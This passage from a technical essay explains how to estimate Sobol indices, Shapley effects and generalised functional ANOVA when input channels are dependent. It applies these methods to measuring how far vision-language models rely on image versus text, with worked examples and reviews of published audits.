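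A Gaussian process is a surrogate that predicts the score at an untested input from the scores at similar inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend 10 to 100 runs per input for Gaussian processes, and 100 to 1,000 for two other types of surrogate based on regression trees and splines. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between calculating the indices from the average prediction alone and repeating the calculation over many functions that fit the data. The repeated calculation also shows how uncertain the indices are because of the limited data. For text or photographs, the analyst first has to define similarity, for example as distance between embeddings, and the surrogate will predict poorly if that definition is poor.

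Given-data estimators use existing runs, such as those in an assistant's logs. To estimate a first-order index, the analyst groups the runs by the value of one channel, averages the scores in each group and divides the variance of these averages by the total variance. Small groups inflate the estimate because their averages differ by chance. With 300 runs in 30 equal groups, a channel with no effect still gets an index of about 0.10. In real logs the channels also depend on one another, so the index estimated for a picture can include the effect of the question.

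In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) applied polynomial chaos to two classifiers used for quality control. One was ResNet18, a neural network they trained further to recognise six conditions of a weld seam. They made 1,000 versions of a single image, varying the brightness from 0 to 2 times the original, the rotation by up to 30 degrees either way and the tilt by up to 20 degrees. They then fitted polynomials of up to degree four to the log-odds of a class, and the resulting surrogate had a relative error of 0.057.

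| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Tilt | 0.370 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

Adding the interactions gives total indices of 0.689 for tilt, 0.424 for brightness and 0.297 for rotation. Interactions account for 35% of the variance, so testing one change at a time would have missed much of what affects this classifier.

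The other classifier checks the emblems on BMW cars. Bahr and colleagues photographed emblems under a lamp at 100 combinations of rotation and brightness. Brightness accounted for 0.229 of the variance, rotation for 0.368 and their interaction for 0.403. I would not rely on the interaction being the largest share, because the surrogate's relative error was 0.23 and it may have had as many as 42 coefficients fitted to only 100 photographs. Its polynomials went up to degree six in one variable and five in the other.

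The indices in the weld study describe changes to one image, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether they would hold for others. Brightness, rotation and tilt are all properties of one input channel, the image. The study therefore shows that the calculation works on an image model, but it doesn't measure how much a multimodal model relies on its image.

### Software and checks

Several free packages carry out these calculations. SALib, a Python library, uses Jansen's formula for the total index and a different one for the first-order index. It centres the scores first because the estimates can otherwise be biased. *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models* (Rohr and Nardini, 2025) used SALib to vary ten parameters of a simulated tumour, with 512 rows and 6,144 samples. SciPy, also in Python, has a similar function that also accepts scores calculated elsewhere, which is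 convenient when the model runs on a provider's servers. *sensobol* offers Jansen's formulas for both indices in R, and SciML's *Sobol Method* includes a Jansen option in Julia. These packages work with numbers, so the analyst must write the code that turns each row into a prompt.

Mistakes are common in that code, and testing it on a function with known indices can expose them. The analyst temporarily replaces the model with a script that returns, for example, the earlier score U + 2T + 2UT, and runs the rest of the code unchanged. With each channel on half the time, the first-order indices should be near 0.286 for the instruction and 0.643 for the tool result.

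SALib can return meaningless indices without an error message if the sampling and analysis settings don't match. For example, with four channels and 500 rows, the basic design produces 3,000 scores, six per row. By default, SALib's analysis function also estimates pairwise interactions, which requires ten scores per row. Since 3,000 is divisible by ten, the function would treat the scores as 300 rows.

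Standard test functions help show how many rows are enough. SciPy's example uses the Ishigami function, which has three inputs. The third input has no effect on its own, so its first-order index is 0, but its total index is 0.244. With 1,024 rows (5,120 runs), SciPy estimated these indices as 0.003 and 0.242, but its documentation recommends at least 4,096 rows for a problem with three inputs.

A dummy channel, which the model never sees, tests something different for each index. With a repeatable score, changing the dummy leaves the score exactly the same, so Jansen's total index for it is exactly zero however few rows there are. Any other result means that the score varies between runs or that the code has changed something else. The dummy's first-order estimate, on the other hand, does vary with sampling error, so it shows how large an index can appear by chance. In the *sensobol* demonstration,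 the third input had an estimated total index of 0.035, but the package's dummy estimate was higher, so Puy and colleagues could not distinguish it from approximation error. (The package calculates the dummy's total index in a way that allows for sampling error.)

Negative first-order indices are also a sign of estimation error, since a share of variance can't be negative. A value of −0.01 for an unimportant channel is harmless. According to SAFE Toolbox, another sensitivity analysis package, an index whose true value is zero can come out slightly negative even with a very large sample. A value of −0.2 means the sample is too small or the code is wrong. Jansen's total index is an average of squares and can never be negative, so a lack of negative total indices doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. More useful signs of error are a first-order index well above the same channel's total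 index, or first-order indices that add up to much more than one.

To check convergence, the analyst recalculates the indices from the first 64, 128, 256 and 512 rows, which takes no new runs. If the indices are still changing, the analyst can add more rows to the existing ones. Published advice on how many runs are enough varies enormously. SAFE Toolbox suggests 1,000 to 10,000 runs or more per input, while in the 2020 benchmark Jansen's formula ranked inputs almost perfectly from about 40 to 60 runs per input. The benchmark figure is for ranking, which is easier than estimating the indices' values, and the benchmark's test functions had a few dominant inputs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) likewise used only 32 rows (3,936 runs) to rank 121 regions of an image.

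With N = 500 and four channels, there are 750 runs per channel, which should be plenty to find the most important channel but may be too few to distinguish an index of 0.20 from one of 0.25. Adding rows doesn't remove the effect of run-to-run noise on the total indices, so estimates that have converged can still be biased.

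## When channels depend on one another

Sobol indices are shares of variance only if the channels are independent. Iooss and Lemaître assume independence throughout their review and refer readers elsewhere for dependent inputs. The channels of multimodal models and agents are seldom independent. Captions describe the pictures they accompany, search engines return documents that match a query, and an agent's tool results depend on its calls.

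### What goes wrong

Suppose a model receives a photograph with a caption and has to say whether there is a chair. Let X1 be 1 if the photograph shows a chair and −1 if it doesn't, and let X2 be 1 or −1 depending on whether the caption mentions one. Half the photographs show a chair, and the caption agrees with the photograph nine times in ten. Each channel then has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The invented score is

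Y = X1 + X2

The score is 2 when both channels indicate a chair, −2 when neither does and 0 when they disagree. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

To find the photograph's first-order index, we average the score over the captions that go with each kind of photograph. The average is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with a chair and −1.8 without one. These averages have a variance of 3.24, so the index is 3.24/3.6 = 0.9. For the total index, we hold the caption fixed. If it mentions a chair, the score is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its variance is 0.36. The variance is the same for the other caption, so the total index is 0.36/3.6 = 0.1. The caption has the same two indices as the photograph.

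The first-order indices therefore add up to 1.8 and the total indices to 0.2. If the channels were independent, all four indices would be 0.5. Each total index is also far below its first-order index, which would indicate an error if the channels were independent but is correct here. The photograph's first-order index includes most of the caption's effect, because anyone who sees the photograph can usually guess the caption. Its total index is small because someone who has already read the caption learns little more from the photograph.

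Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If the caption contradicted the photograph nine times in ten, each channel's first-order index would be 0.1 and its total index 0.9. An analyst would mistake this gap for a strong interaction, even though the score just adds the two channels' contributions.

Functional ANOVA fails because its parts are now correlated. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows this for weighted sums. For this score, the usual averages give 1.8X1 as the photograph's part and 1.8X2 as the caption's, which leaves −0.8(X1 + X2) as an "interaction". The variances of the three parts add up to 8.78, more than twice the variance of the score.

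When channels depend on one another, a total index of zero means only that the other channels are enough to determine the score, as Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. The model may still use the channel, which a zero would rule out if the channels were independent. For example, if the caption always agreed with the photograph, both total indices would be zero even though the model uses both.

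### Breaking up the pairs

The simplest remedy is to sample photographs and captions separately and accept that some pairs won't match. The ordinary indices then apply, and each channel in the example gets 0.5. These indices measure how much the model's output depends on each channel, including on combinations that users never send. A photograph of a kitchen may be paired with a caption about a beach, and the model may react to the contradiction instead of using either source.

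Pick-freeze code can accidentally break up only some of the pairs. If matrices A and B contain real pairs, each hybrid row still combines a photograph from one pair with a caption from another. In the example, Jansen's formulas would give a first-order index of 0.72 and a total index of 0.28, which are wrong for both real pairs and independent draws. The analyst has to shuffle the captions in A and B as well.

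### Keeping the pairs

Alternatively, the analyst can draw each channel conditionally on the others. To estimate the caption's total index, the analyst keeps the photograph and draws a new caption from those that could plausibly accompany it. Iooss and Prieur trace a general version of this procedure to work by Kucherenko and colleagues in 2012. The procedure handles any form of dependence, but the analyst must know the conditional distributions and be able to draw from them.

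For captions, the analyst could ask several people to describe each photograph or sample several descriptions from a captioning model. With only existing data, the analyst can use similar cases in place of conditional draws. Bachoc describes a nearest-neighbour method of this kind in lecture slides on Shapley effects. As with Gaussian processes, the result depends on how the analyst measures similarity.

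This analysis doesn't work on a dataset with one unique caption per photograph. Each caption identifies its photograph, so we can't redraw one while holding the other fixed. If these are the only two channels, both first-order indices are 1 and both total indices are 0, whichever channel the model reads.

The main objection to keeping the pairs is that a channel can get credit that belongs to another. Suppose the model never reads the caption:

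Y = X1
S2 = 0.8² = 0.64

The caption has a first-order index of 0.64 because it predicts what the photograph shows. Its total index is 0, which correctly indicates that the model does not need it. But the photograph's total index is only 0.36, although the photograph alone determines the score.

### Merging dependent channels

If the photograph and caption depend on each other but not on the question, the analyst can merge them into one channel. The pair and the question are then independent, and the ordinary indices are valid for both. They show how much the answer depends on the photograph and caption together, and how much it depends on the question. In the example without a question, the merged channel has an index of 1.

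Iooss and Prieur object that the analyst may still need an index for each member of the group. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, address the case where the inputs in each pair depend on each other but the pairs are independent. They first divide the variance among the pairs in the ordinary way, then divide each pair's part between its members using the generalised functional ANOVA described below. Merging is a sensible first step when the dependence stays within clear groups, because it doesn't require mismatched pairs or conditional draws within a group.

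### Shapley effects

One way to divide variance within a group is to put the channels in order and give each one only the variance it adds to those before it. In the example, if the photograph comes first, it gets 0.9 and the caption gets the remaining 0.1. If the caption comes first, the shares are reversed. Methods that remove the overlap between inputs before analysing them, such as one by Mara and Tarantola in 2012, also require choosing an order, which Chastaing and colleagues raise as a drawback.

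Shapley effects avoid the choice by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here, the value of a set u of channels is the share of variance that someone could explain by knowing those channels:

v(u) = Var(E[Y | Xu]) / Var(Y)

The Shapley effect of channel i is the average increase in v when channel i is added to the channels before it, taken over all orders of the channels. In the example, both channels get (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The effects always sum to one, and they are never negative because knowing another channel can't reduce the variance explained.

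For independent channels, Owen proved in 2014 that this rule splits each interaction share equally among the channels involved. In the chair example with two kinds of question, the interaction share was 0.137, so the image gets 0.665 + 0.069 = 0.734 and the question gets 0.266. (Shapley's rule can also divide up a single prediction, and Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, connect the two uses.)

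With independent channels, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices. With two dependent channels, it is halfway between the two indices, but with three it can fall outside their range. Iooss and Prieur give the example Y = X1 + X2X3, where X1 and X3 are correlated. If all three inputs have unit variance and the correlation is 0.7, X3 has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.291.

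A Shapley effect doesn't separate interaction from dependence, which *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation. Each increase in v can contain a channel's own effect, its interactions and the effects of dependence, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. In the earlier cat example, the picture and question were independent and acted only in combination. Their Shapley effects are 0.5 each, the same as for the photograph and caption, which are strongly dependent and don't interact. The analyst should therefore also report the first-order and total indices, which differ between the two examples.

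A channel can also have a large Shapley effect even if the model ignores it. When the score is X1 alone, the caption's Shapley effect is 0.64/2 = 0.32. Owen and Prieur show that in the extreme case, where two inputs determine each other, their Shapley effects are always equal. If each photograph had its own unique caption, the photograph and the caption would have equal Shapley effects even if the model never used the caption.

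### Generalised functional ANOVA

Another approach adapts the decomposition to dependent channels. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Hooker proposed in 2007. The score is still a sum of parts, but each part only has to be uncorrelated with functions of some, but not all, of its channels. For example, the interaction between photograph and caption must be uncorrelated with anything that depends on the photograph alone or the caption alone, while the photograph's part and the caption's part may be correlated with each other.

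In the example, the parts are X1 for the photograph, X2 for the caption and zero for the interaction, so the spurious interaction disappears. Each channel's share is the variance of its part plus its covariance with the other part, divided by the variance of the score:

(1 + 0.8) / 3.6 = 0.5

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, report the two terms separately, as structural and correlative contributions. Here they are 0.278 and 0.222 of the variance for each channel. If the model ignores the caption, the caption's part of the decomposition is zero, and so is its share of the variance.

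| Method | Y = X1 + X2, each channel | Y = X1, photograph | Y = X1, caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent draws, first-order and total | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Real pairs, first-order | 0.9 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Real pairs, total | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Real pairs, Shapley effect | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Real pairs, generalised functional ANOVA | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Owen and Prieur have two objections to this method. The first is that a share can be negative. Take Y = X1 + 2X2 with a correlation of −0.8. The variance is 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, and the covariance between X1 and 2X2 is −1.6. The first channel's share is (1 − 1.6)/1.8 = −0.33 and the second's is 1.33, whereas their Shapley effects are 0.2 and 0.8. A channel that the model ignores would have a share of zero and so rank above the first channel, which the model uses. Reporting the structural and correlative terms separately shows why a share is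 negative, but the shares still can't serve as a simple ranking.

They also object that the theory excludes many real distributions. Chastaing and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover distributions in which some combinations of inputs never occur, or even correlated normal variables. Il Idrissi and colleagues weakened the condition to require, roughly, that no set of inputs completely determines another and that the dependence stays short of an extreme limit.

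For channels with a few possible values, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), also by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, gives an exact solution for any form of dependence. It extends the functions behind the Walsh–Hadamard transform by dividing each one by the probability of the values involved, then finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. An ordinary computer can do this for up to about 10,000 combinations, enough for 13 on/off channels. The method also works when some combinations are impossible, but there may then be more than one decomposition. For example, if the caption always matches the photograph, X1 + X2, 2X1 and 2X2 are the same score, and how to divide it between the two channels can't be determined from the data.

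Photographs and documents have too many possible values for this unless the analyst first reduces each one to a few features, such as whether it shows or mentions a chair. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses ensembles of decision trees to estimate the decomposition for an image model, because no closed formula exists for dependent inputs in standard learning settings.

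### The function or its behaviour on real inputs

The dispute over whether to break up the pairs is partly about what an analyst should measure. Iooss and Prieur treat dependence as a fact about the inputs, so nobody can change the variance of one without affecting the others. Il Idrissi and colleagues warn that routinely assuming independence can give improper insights. They consider indices on the real distribution suitable when the dependence is inherent to what the analyst is studying. But in the same paper they use an independent copy of the inputs to measure pure interaction, so the two approaches can complement each other.

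One argument for using real pairs is that independent sampling can give mismatched pairs too much influence on the results. In the chair example, half the pairs disagree when the analyst draws photographs and captions independently, compared with a tenth of real pairs. If the model refuses to answer when the two contradict each other, much of the variance may come from refusals that users would seldom see.

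The case for drawing channels independently is strongest when they are nearly duplicates. On perfectly matched pairs, a model that reads only the photograph can give the same answers as one that reads only the caption. No index based on those answers can distinguish the two models. Only mismatched pairs can. Some combinations of rainfall and river flow may never occur in nature, but anyone, including an attacker, can attach a false caption to a photograph.

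The earlier example with neutral and leading questions shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the model's four probabilities stay the same, but 90% of questions about pictures with a chair are leading and 90% of questions about pictures without one are neutral.

| | Independent draws | Real pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image, first-order | 0.665 | 0.919 |
| Question, first-order | 0.198 | 0.806 |
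| Image, total | 0.802 | 0.194 |
| Question, total | 0.335 | 0.081 |

On real pairs, the wording of the question predicts the answer very well, mainly because it indicates what is in the picture. The question's total index falls to 0.081 because wording misleads the model most when a leading question asks about a missing chair, and this case makes up only 5% of real inputs, compared with 25% of independent draws. The low figure correctly describes how much wording matters in current use once the picture is known, but it would falsely reassure someone testing whether a user could mislead the model.

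Independent draws are usually better for finding out what a model relies on, because a channel that the model ignores never gets credit for the output. The analyst can reduce the number of absurd combinations by drawing independently within groups of similar cases. In a group of kitchen scenes, for example, a photograph without a chair may be paired with a caption that mentions one, but never with a caption about a beach. The resulting indices describe variation within each group and leave out the differences between groups.

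### The cost of Shapley effects

Computing Shapley effects requires v(u) for all 2^d − 1 nonempty sets of channels. Song, Nelson and Staum introduced a Monte Carlo algorithm for this in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. The algorithm goes through orders of the channels, adding one channel at a time and estimating how much of the variance comes from the channels added so far. For each estimate, it redraws those channels conditionally on the rest, typically three times, and takes the variance of the resulting scores.

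The exact version goes through all d! orders of the channels. Iooss and Prieur used 730,000 runs for a test function with only three inputs. Ten channels have 3.6 million orders, so even three runs per step would take 98 million runs. The random version samples m orders instead. At three runs per step, it takes 3m(d − 1) runs, plus a separate sample for the overall variance. For four channels and 1,000 orders, that is 9,000 runs plus the separate sample, compared with 3,000 runs for pick-freeze sampling with N = 500.

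Later algorithms need less computation. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo's *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* reduces the computational burden from d! × d to 2^d, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten channels, but each set of channels still needs its own variance estimate. Goda's *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) needs only (d + 1)N runs, or 2,500 for four channels with N = 500. When channels are dependent, his algorithm also requires conditional draws, which may be harder to obtain than the model runs.

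A surrogate can reduce the number of real runs further when the inputs are numerical. Iooss and Prieur fitted Gaussian processes to a test function with three inputs, two of them correlated, and calculated Shapley effects from 82,000 surrogate predictions. A surrogate built from 200 real runs explained 98% of the variance and gave satisfactory estimates. One built from 50 runs explained 78%, and its estimates were much less precise.

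Variation between reruns biases these estimates too. Song and colleagues' algorithm credits the noise variance s² to the first channel added, and each channel comes first in 1/d of the orders. A channel that is irrelevant and independent of the others therefore gets a share of s²/d divided by the total variance, including noise. With four channels and the earlier values of 0.06 for the systematic variance and 0.04 for the noise, each such channel gets 0.10. Averaging repeated runs reduces this bias, as it does for total indices.

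Most of this computation is unnecessary when each channel has only a few possible values and the same inputs always give the same score. The example with neutral and leading questions has four combinations, so four scores are enough to calculate every index in its table, as well as the Shapley effects (0.556 for the image and 0.444 for the question on real pairs) and the generalised functional ANOVA.

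## Measuring image against text in multimodal models

No published study seems to have estimated Sobol indices for a multimodal model's image and text as whole channels, or screened them with the Morris method. The closest recent work, *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026), changes the image, the text or both and compares how often and how badly the model fails. It searches the possible changes instead of drawing them from a reference distribution, so its results aren't shares of variance. The evidence on how much models depend on image against text therefore comes from related methods, one of which already collects all the scores needed to calculate Sobol indices.

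### Scoring every question with every image

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, wanted to know whether a model's accuracy depended on combining image and text. Their method is called empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. It takes N cases, each with one text and one image, and has four steps:

1. Run the model on every text with every image. This gives an N × N grid of scores, with a row for each text and a column for each image.
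2. Average each row, each column and the whole grid.
3. For each original pair, replace the model's score with the row mean plus the column mean minus the grand mean.
4. Compare the accuracy of the new scores with that of the original ones.

This is a functional ANOVA with two channels. Here f0 is the grand mean, a row mean minus f0 is the text's part, and a column mean minus f0 is the image's part. The new score is the sum of these three, so EMAP removes exactly the interaction. Hessel and Lee cite Sobol′'s 2001 paper and extend a method Giles Hooker published in 2004. They prove that no other sum of a text part and an image part comes closer to the full grid in squared error.

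Their worked example has three texts and three images. The scores are log-odds for a yes-or-no label, with the scores for the original pairs on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column mean | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first pair, the new score is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.80, instead of −1.3. The other two pairs go from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. Hessel and Lee don't compute Sobol indices, but the same grid gives them. The variance is 1.238 for the nine scores, 0.690 for the row means and 0.127 for the column means, which leaves 0.421 for the interaction. Dividing by the total variance gives first-order indices of 0.557 for the text and 0.103 for the image, and a share of 0.340 for the interaction.

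The interaction accounts for a third of the variance, but removing it doesn't change any of the three predicted labels, because no score on the diagonal changes sign. A drop in accuracy under EMAP shows that the model needs interactions to get answers right. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still combine image and text in ways that seldom change the label.

Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT, a model from 2019 that chooses from a fixed list of answers. On VQA2, a set of questions about photographs, removing the interactions between image and question cut its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On GQA, a similar set, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. The makers of both sets had balanced them so that a model would need the image and the question together.

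Always giving the most common answer would have scored only 23.4% on VQA2, so the parts that remained after EMAP still carried information. Most of that information probably came from the questions, because text-only models scored 44.3% on the full VQA2 test set. EMAP can't confirm this because it adds the text's part and the image's part together. The first-order indices could confirm it without further runs.

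The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In six of them, EMAP changed the best model's score by at most 0.4 points. In one sentiment task, the best model scored 80.9%, and still scored 80.7% without its interactions between image and text. A simple additive model scored 76.1%, so nearly all of the best model's lead must have come from better use of the image or the text separately.

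The grid takes N² runs. For VQA2 and GQA, Hessel and Lee drew 15 random samples of 500 cases from each set, and each sample took 250,000 runs. That is practical for a small model like LXMERT but takes a lot of compute for a large one. Only 500 of the 250,000 pairs are real, so the earlier objections to mismatched pairs apply to almost the whole grid.

Pick-freeze sampling needs only 4N runs for two channels, or 2,000 with N = 500. A grid of 45 questions and 45 images takes about as many (2,025) and also gives an average for each question and each image. Averaging over only 45 images leaves a little of the interaction in each question's average, but this raises the question channel's first-order index by at most about 0.02. The bigger drawback is that 45 questions may not represent the whole set.

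### A perfect image reader with a first-order index of zero

Suppose an analyst has photographs of a chair, a dog and a bus, and asks a model whether each photograph contains each object. The model's score for "yes" is 3 when the object is there and 0 when it isn't.

| | Chair photograph | Dog photograph | Bus photograph | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is there a chair?" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
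| "Is there a dog?" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Is there a bus?" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Column mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variance is 2. The row means are all equal, as are the column means, so both first-order indices are 0 and the interaction's share of the variance is 1. This model reads every photograph correctly, but only the image's total index, which is 1, shows that it uses them. The same result occurred in the earlier cat example, which used two opposite questions instead of three ordinary ones.

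If the model tended to answer "yes" about chairs, every score for the chair question might be 3 higher. That row would then be 6, 3 and 3, with a mean of 4. The grand mean would rise to 2, and the row means would be 4, 1 and 1, with a variance of 2. The interaction would still contribute 2, so the total variance would be 4. The question's first-order index and the interaction's share would both be 0.5.

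The image's total index has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although changing the photograph alters each score by as much as before. The variance involving the image is 2 in both cases, so an analyst comparing two models should report the variances as well as the indices.

An on/off design gives another set of indices for the same perfect reader. Suppose the original pair is the chair photograph and the chair question, and the replacements are the dog photograph and the bus question. The original pair scores 3, and replacing the photograph, the question or both gives 0. The image, the question and their interaction then each account for a third of the variance. The image's first-order index is 0.333 in this design and 0 in the grid because the on/off design starts from a case where the answer is "yes", and after either replacement the answer is no longer "yes".

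*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four conditions to 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and measures accuracy. It replaces images and questions with ones from other cases. If a benchmark needs both inputs, accuracy should fall to chance when either is replaced. Only four benchmarks came close to this pattern, including POPE and MME, which ask questions with opposite answers about the same images.

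On GQA, models scored 26 points above chance when given the right question with the wrong image. On MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, models scored 41 points above chance with the right image and the wrong question, which a model can do by picking whichever option fits the picture. The main results came from a majority vote of three 2024 models, but Madaan and colleagues also found both kinds of shortcut in Qwen3-VL, from late 2025.

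These figures show how far one input is enough to find the right answer, but not which input a model relies on when it has both. The same is true of the results in *Mirage* for models that kept most of their accuracy without pictures.

### Where text priors appear

A row mean in the grid is the model's average score for one question over all the images, so it is a convenient measure of the text prior. It is the sum of f0, which is the same for every question and is not included in any index, and the question's main effect in the functional ANOVA. The variance of this main effect across questions gives the question's first-order index.

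In the three-by-three example, adding 3 to the chair question raised the question input's first-order index from 0 to 0.5. Adding 3 to all three questions would raise the grand mean from 1 to 4 but leave every index unchanged, so the row means are worth reporting too.

A high first-order index for the question doesn't prove that the model has a text prior. Suppose 90% of the photographs contain a person and 10% contain a bus. A model that answers every question correctly will answer "yes" far more often to "Is there a person?" than to "Is there a bus?", so the question will have a high first-order index. To correct for this, the analyst can build a second grid from the correct answers and subtract its row means from the model's. Each difference is the model's bias on that question.

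If the model gives the same answer every time, the variance is zero and the indices are undefined, because they divide zero by zero. Using the probability of "yes" as the score usually avoids this, but can be misleading. Suppose the probability varies only between 0.990 and 0.995, and the image causes nearly all of that variation. The image's index would be close to 1, even though changing the image never changes the answer. Reporting the variance next to the indices would show how little the probability varies.

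### Sensitivity to the image is not correct use

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five were multimodal models, two were language models that saw only the question, and one was a classifier that saw only the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model for medical images, said "yes" to every question it answered.

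For 1,852 of the questions, which asked whether a particular finding was present, they kept the question and swapped in another patient's radiograph, once with the same correct answer as the original and once with the opposite answer. They then counted how many of each system's correct answers changed.

| System | Changed when the correct answer flipped | Changed when it stayed the same | Difference |
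| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's difference isn't exactly the gap between its two columns because it didn't answer every question under both swaps.)

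Mistral-Small-4's answers respond to the image, but they change about as often when they should stay the same as when they should flip. The 95% interval for the difference between these two rates runs from −1.0 to 3.9, so the difference may well be zero.

A Sobol index would not reveal this. Mistral-Small-4 changed 10.2% of all its answers, right or wrong, when the correct answer flipped and 11.3% when it didn't. It said "yes" 8.4% of the time, so if "yes" is scored 1 and "no" 0, the variance of its answers is 0.084 × 0.916 = 0.077. If half of the replacement images have the same correct answer as the original, the average rate of change is 0.1075 and the image's total index is about 0.1075 / (2 × 0.077) = 0.70. The same calculation gives at least 0.64 for the four systems that did follow the radiograph, so Mistral-Small-4 would look much like them on the total index alone.

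The analyst can separate the two kinds of sensitivity by splitting the image into two channels, one for whether the finding is present and one for everything else in the radiograph. The four systems that followed the radiograph had balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on present and absent findings) of 62.3% to 68.5% on these questions. If their answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", the presence of the finding would account for about 6% to 14% of the variance in their answers. Most of the image's influence would then come from something other than whether the finding is present.

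Accuracy was also a poor measure of image use. MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%). On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B, mainly because it nearly always answered "yes". On the questions that needed the image, Gemma-4-26B had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for MedGemma-27B-text.

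The audit also shows how much a measured text prior can depend on the replacement rule. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings. When it received random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, it never did. When given the cat photograph, Gemma-4-26B mostly refused to answer, usually on the grounds that there was "no chest".

### Blurring a region or the whole image

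The swaps above replaced the whole radiograph, but usually only part of an image matters for a question. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred only the region that a question was about and measured how far the probabilities of the model's next token moved. The measure, called the Visual Sensitivity Index, is

VSI = KL(P || P′)

where P and P′ are the model's probabilities with the original and the blurred image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P′) over tokens, weighted by P. Despite its name, the VSI is a local measure and not a share of variance.

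Zhang counted a case as insensitive if its VSI was below 0.05. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive. The choice of what to blur made a large difference, as 200 cases on Qwen3-VL-8B show:

| | Median VSI | Insensitive cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant region blurred | 0.09 | 41.5% |
| Whole image blurred | 2.78 | 6.0% |

Blurring whole images suggests that this model nearly always depends on the picture, but blurring only the relevant region suggests that in two out of five cases it hardly depends on the part that should matter. Both results can be true, because a model can infer a chair from the table next to it. Blurring the whole image also produces a much stranger input, though, which may explain some of the larger effect.

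Zhang interprets the insensitive cases as failures to use visual evidence. In 83 of them, a simple classifier trained on each model's image encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's most likely token changed only 2% to 11% of the time. Zhang concludes that the visual information reaches the encoder but doesn't affect the answer, and that the insensitivity can't be due to the blur being too weak.

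That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An encoder can detect blur even when the chair is still recognisable, in which case the answer should stay the same. When the correct answer is "no", the picture may not contain a relevant region to blur. Zhang's method then blurs the whole image if it can't find the object with enough confidence, and otherwise blurs something that isn't the object.

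Some sizeable changes also fall below the threshold and count as insensitive. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.78, the VSI is just under 0.05.

The relationship between sensitivity and error varied by benchmark. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth of cases and zero in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions, the error rate was instead lower in the least sensitive fifth (15.0%) than in the most sensitive fifth (25.0%).

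Different models tended to be insensitive on the same cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models. Two models' image indices are therefore comparable only if both are computed on the same cases.

### Shares from Shapley values

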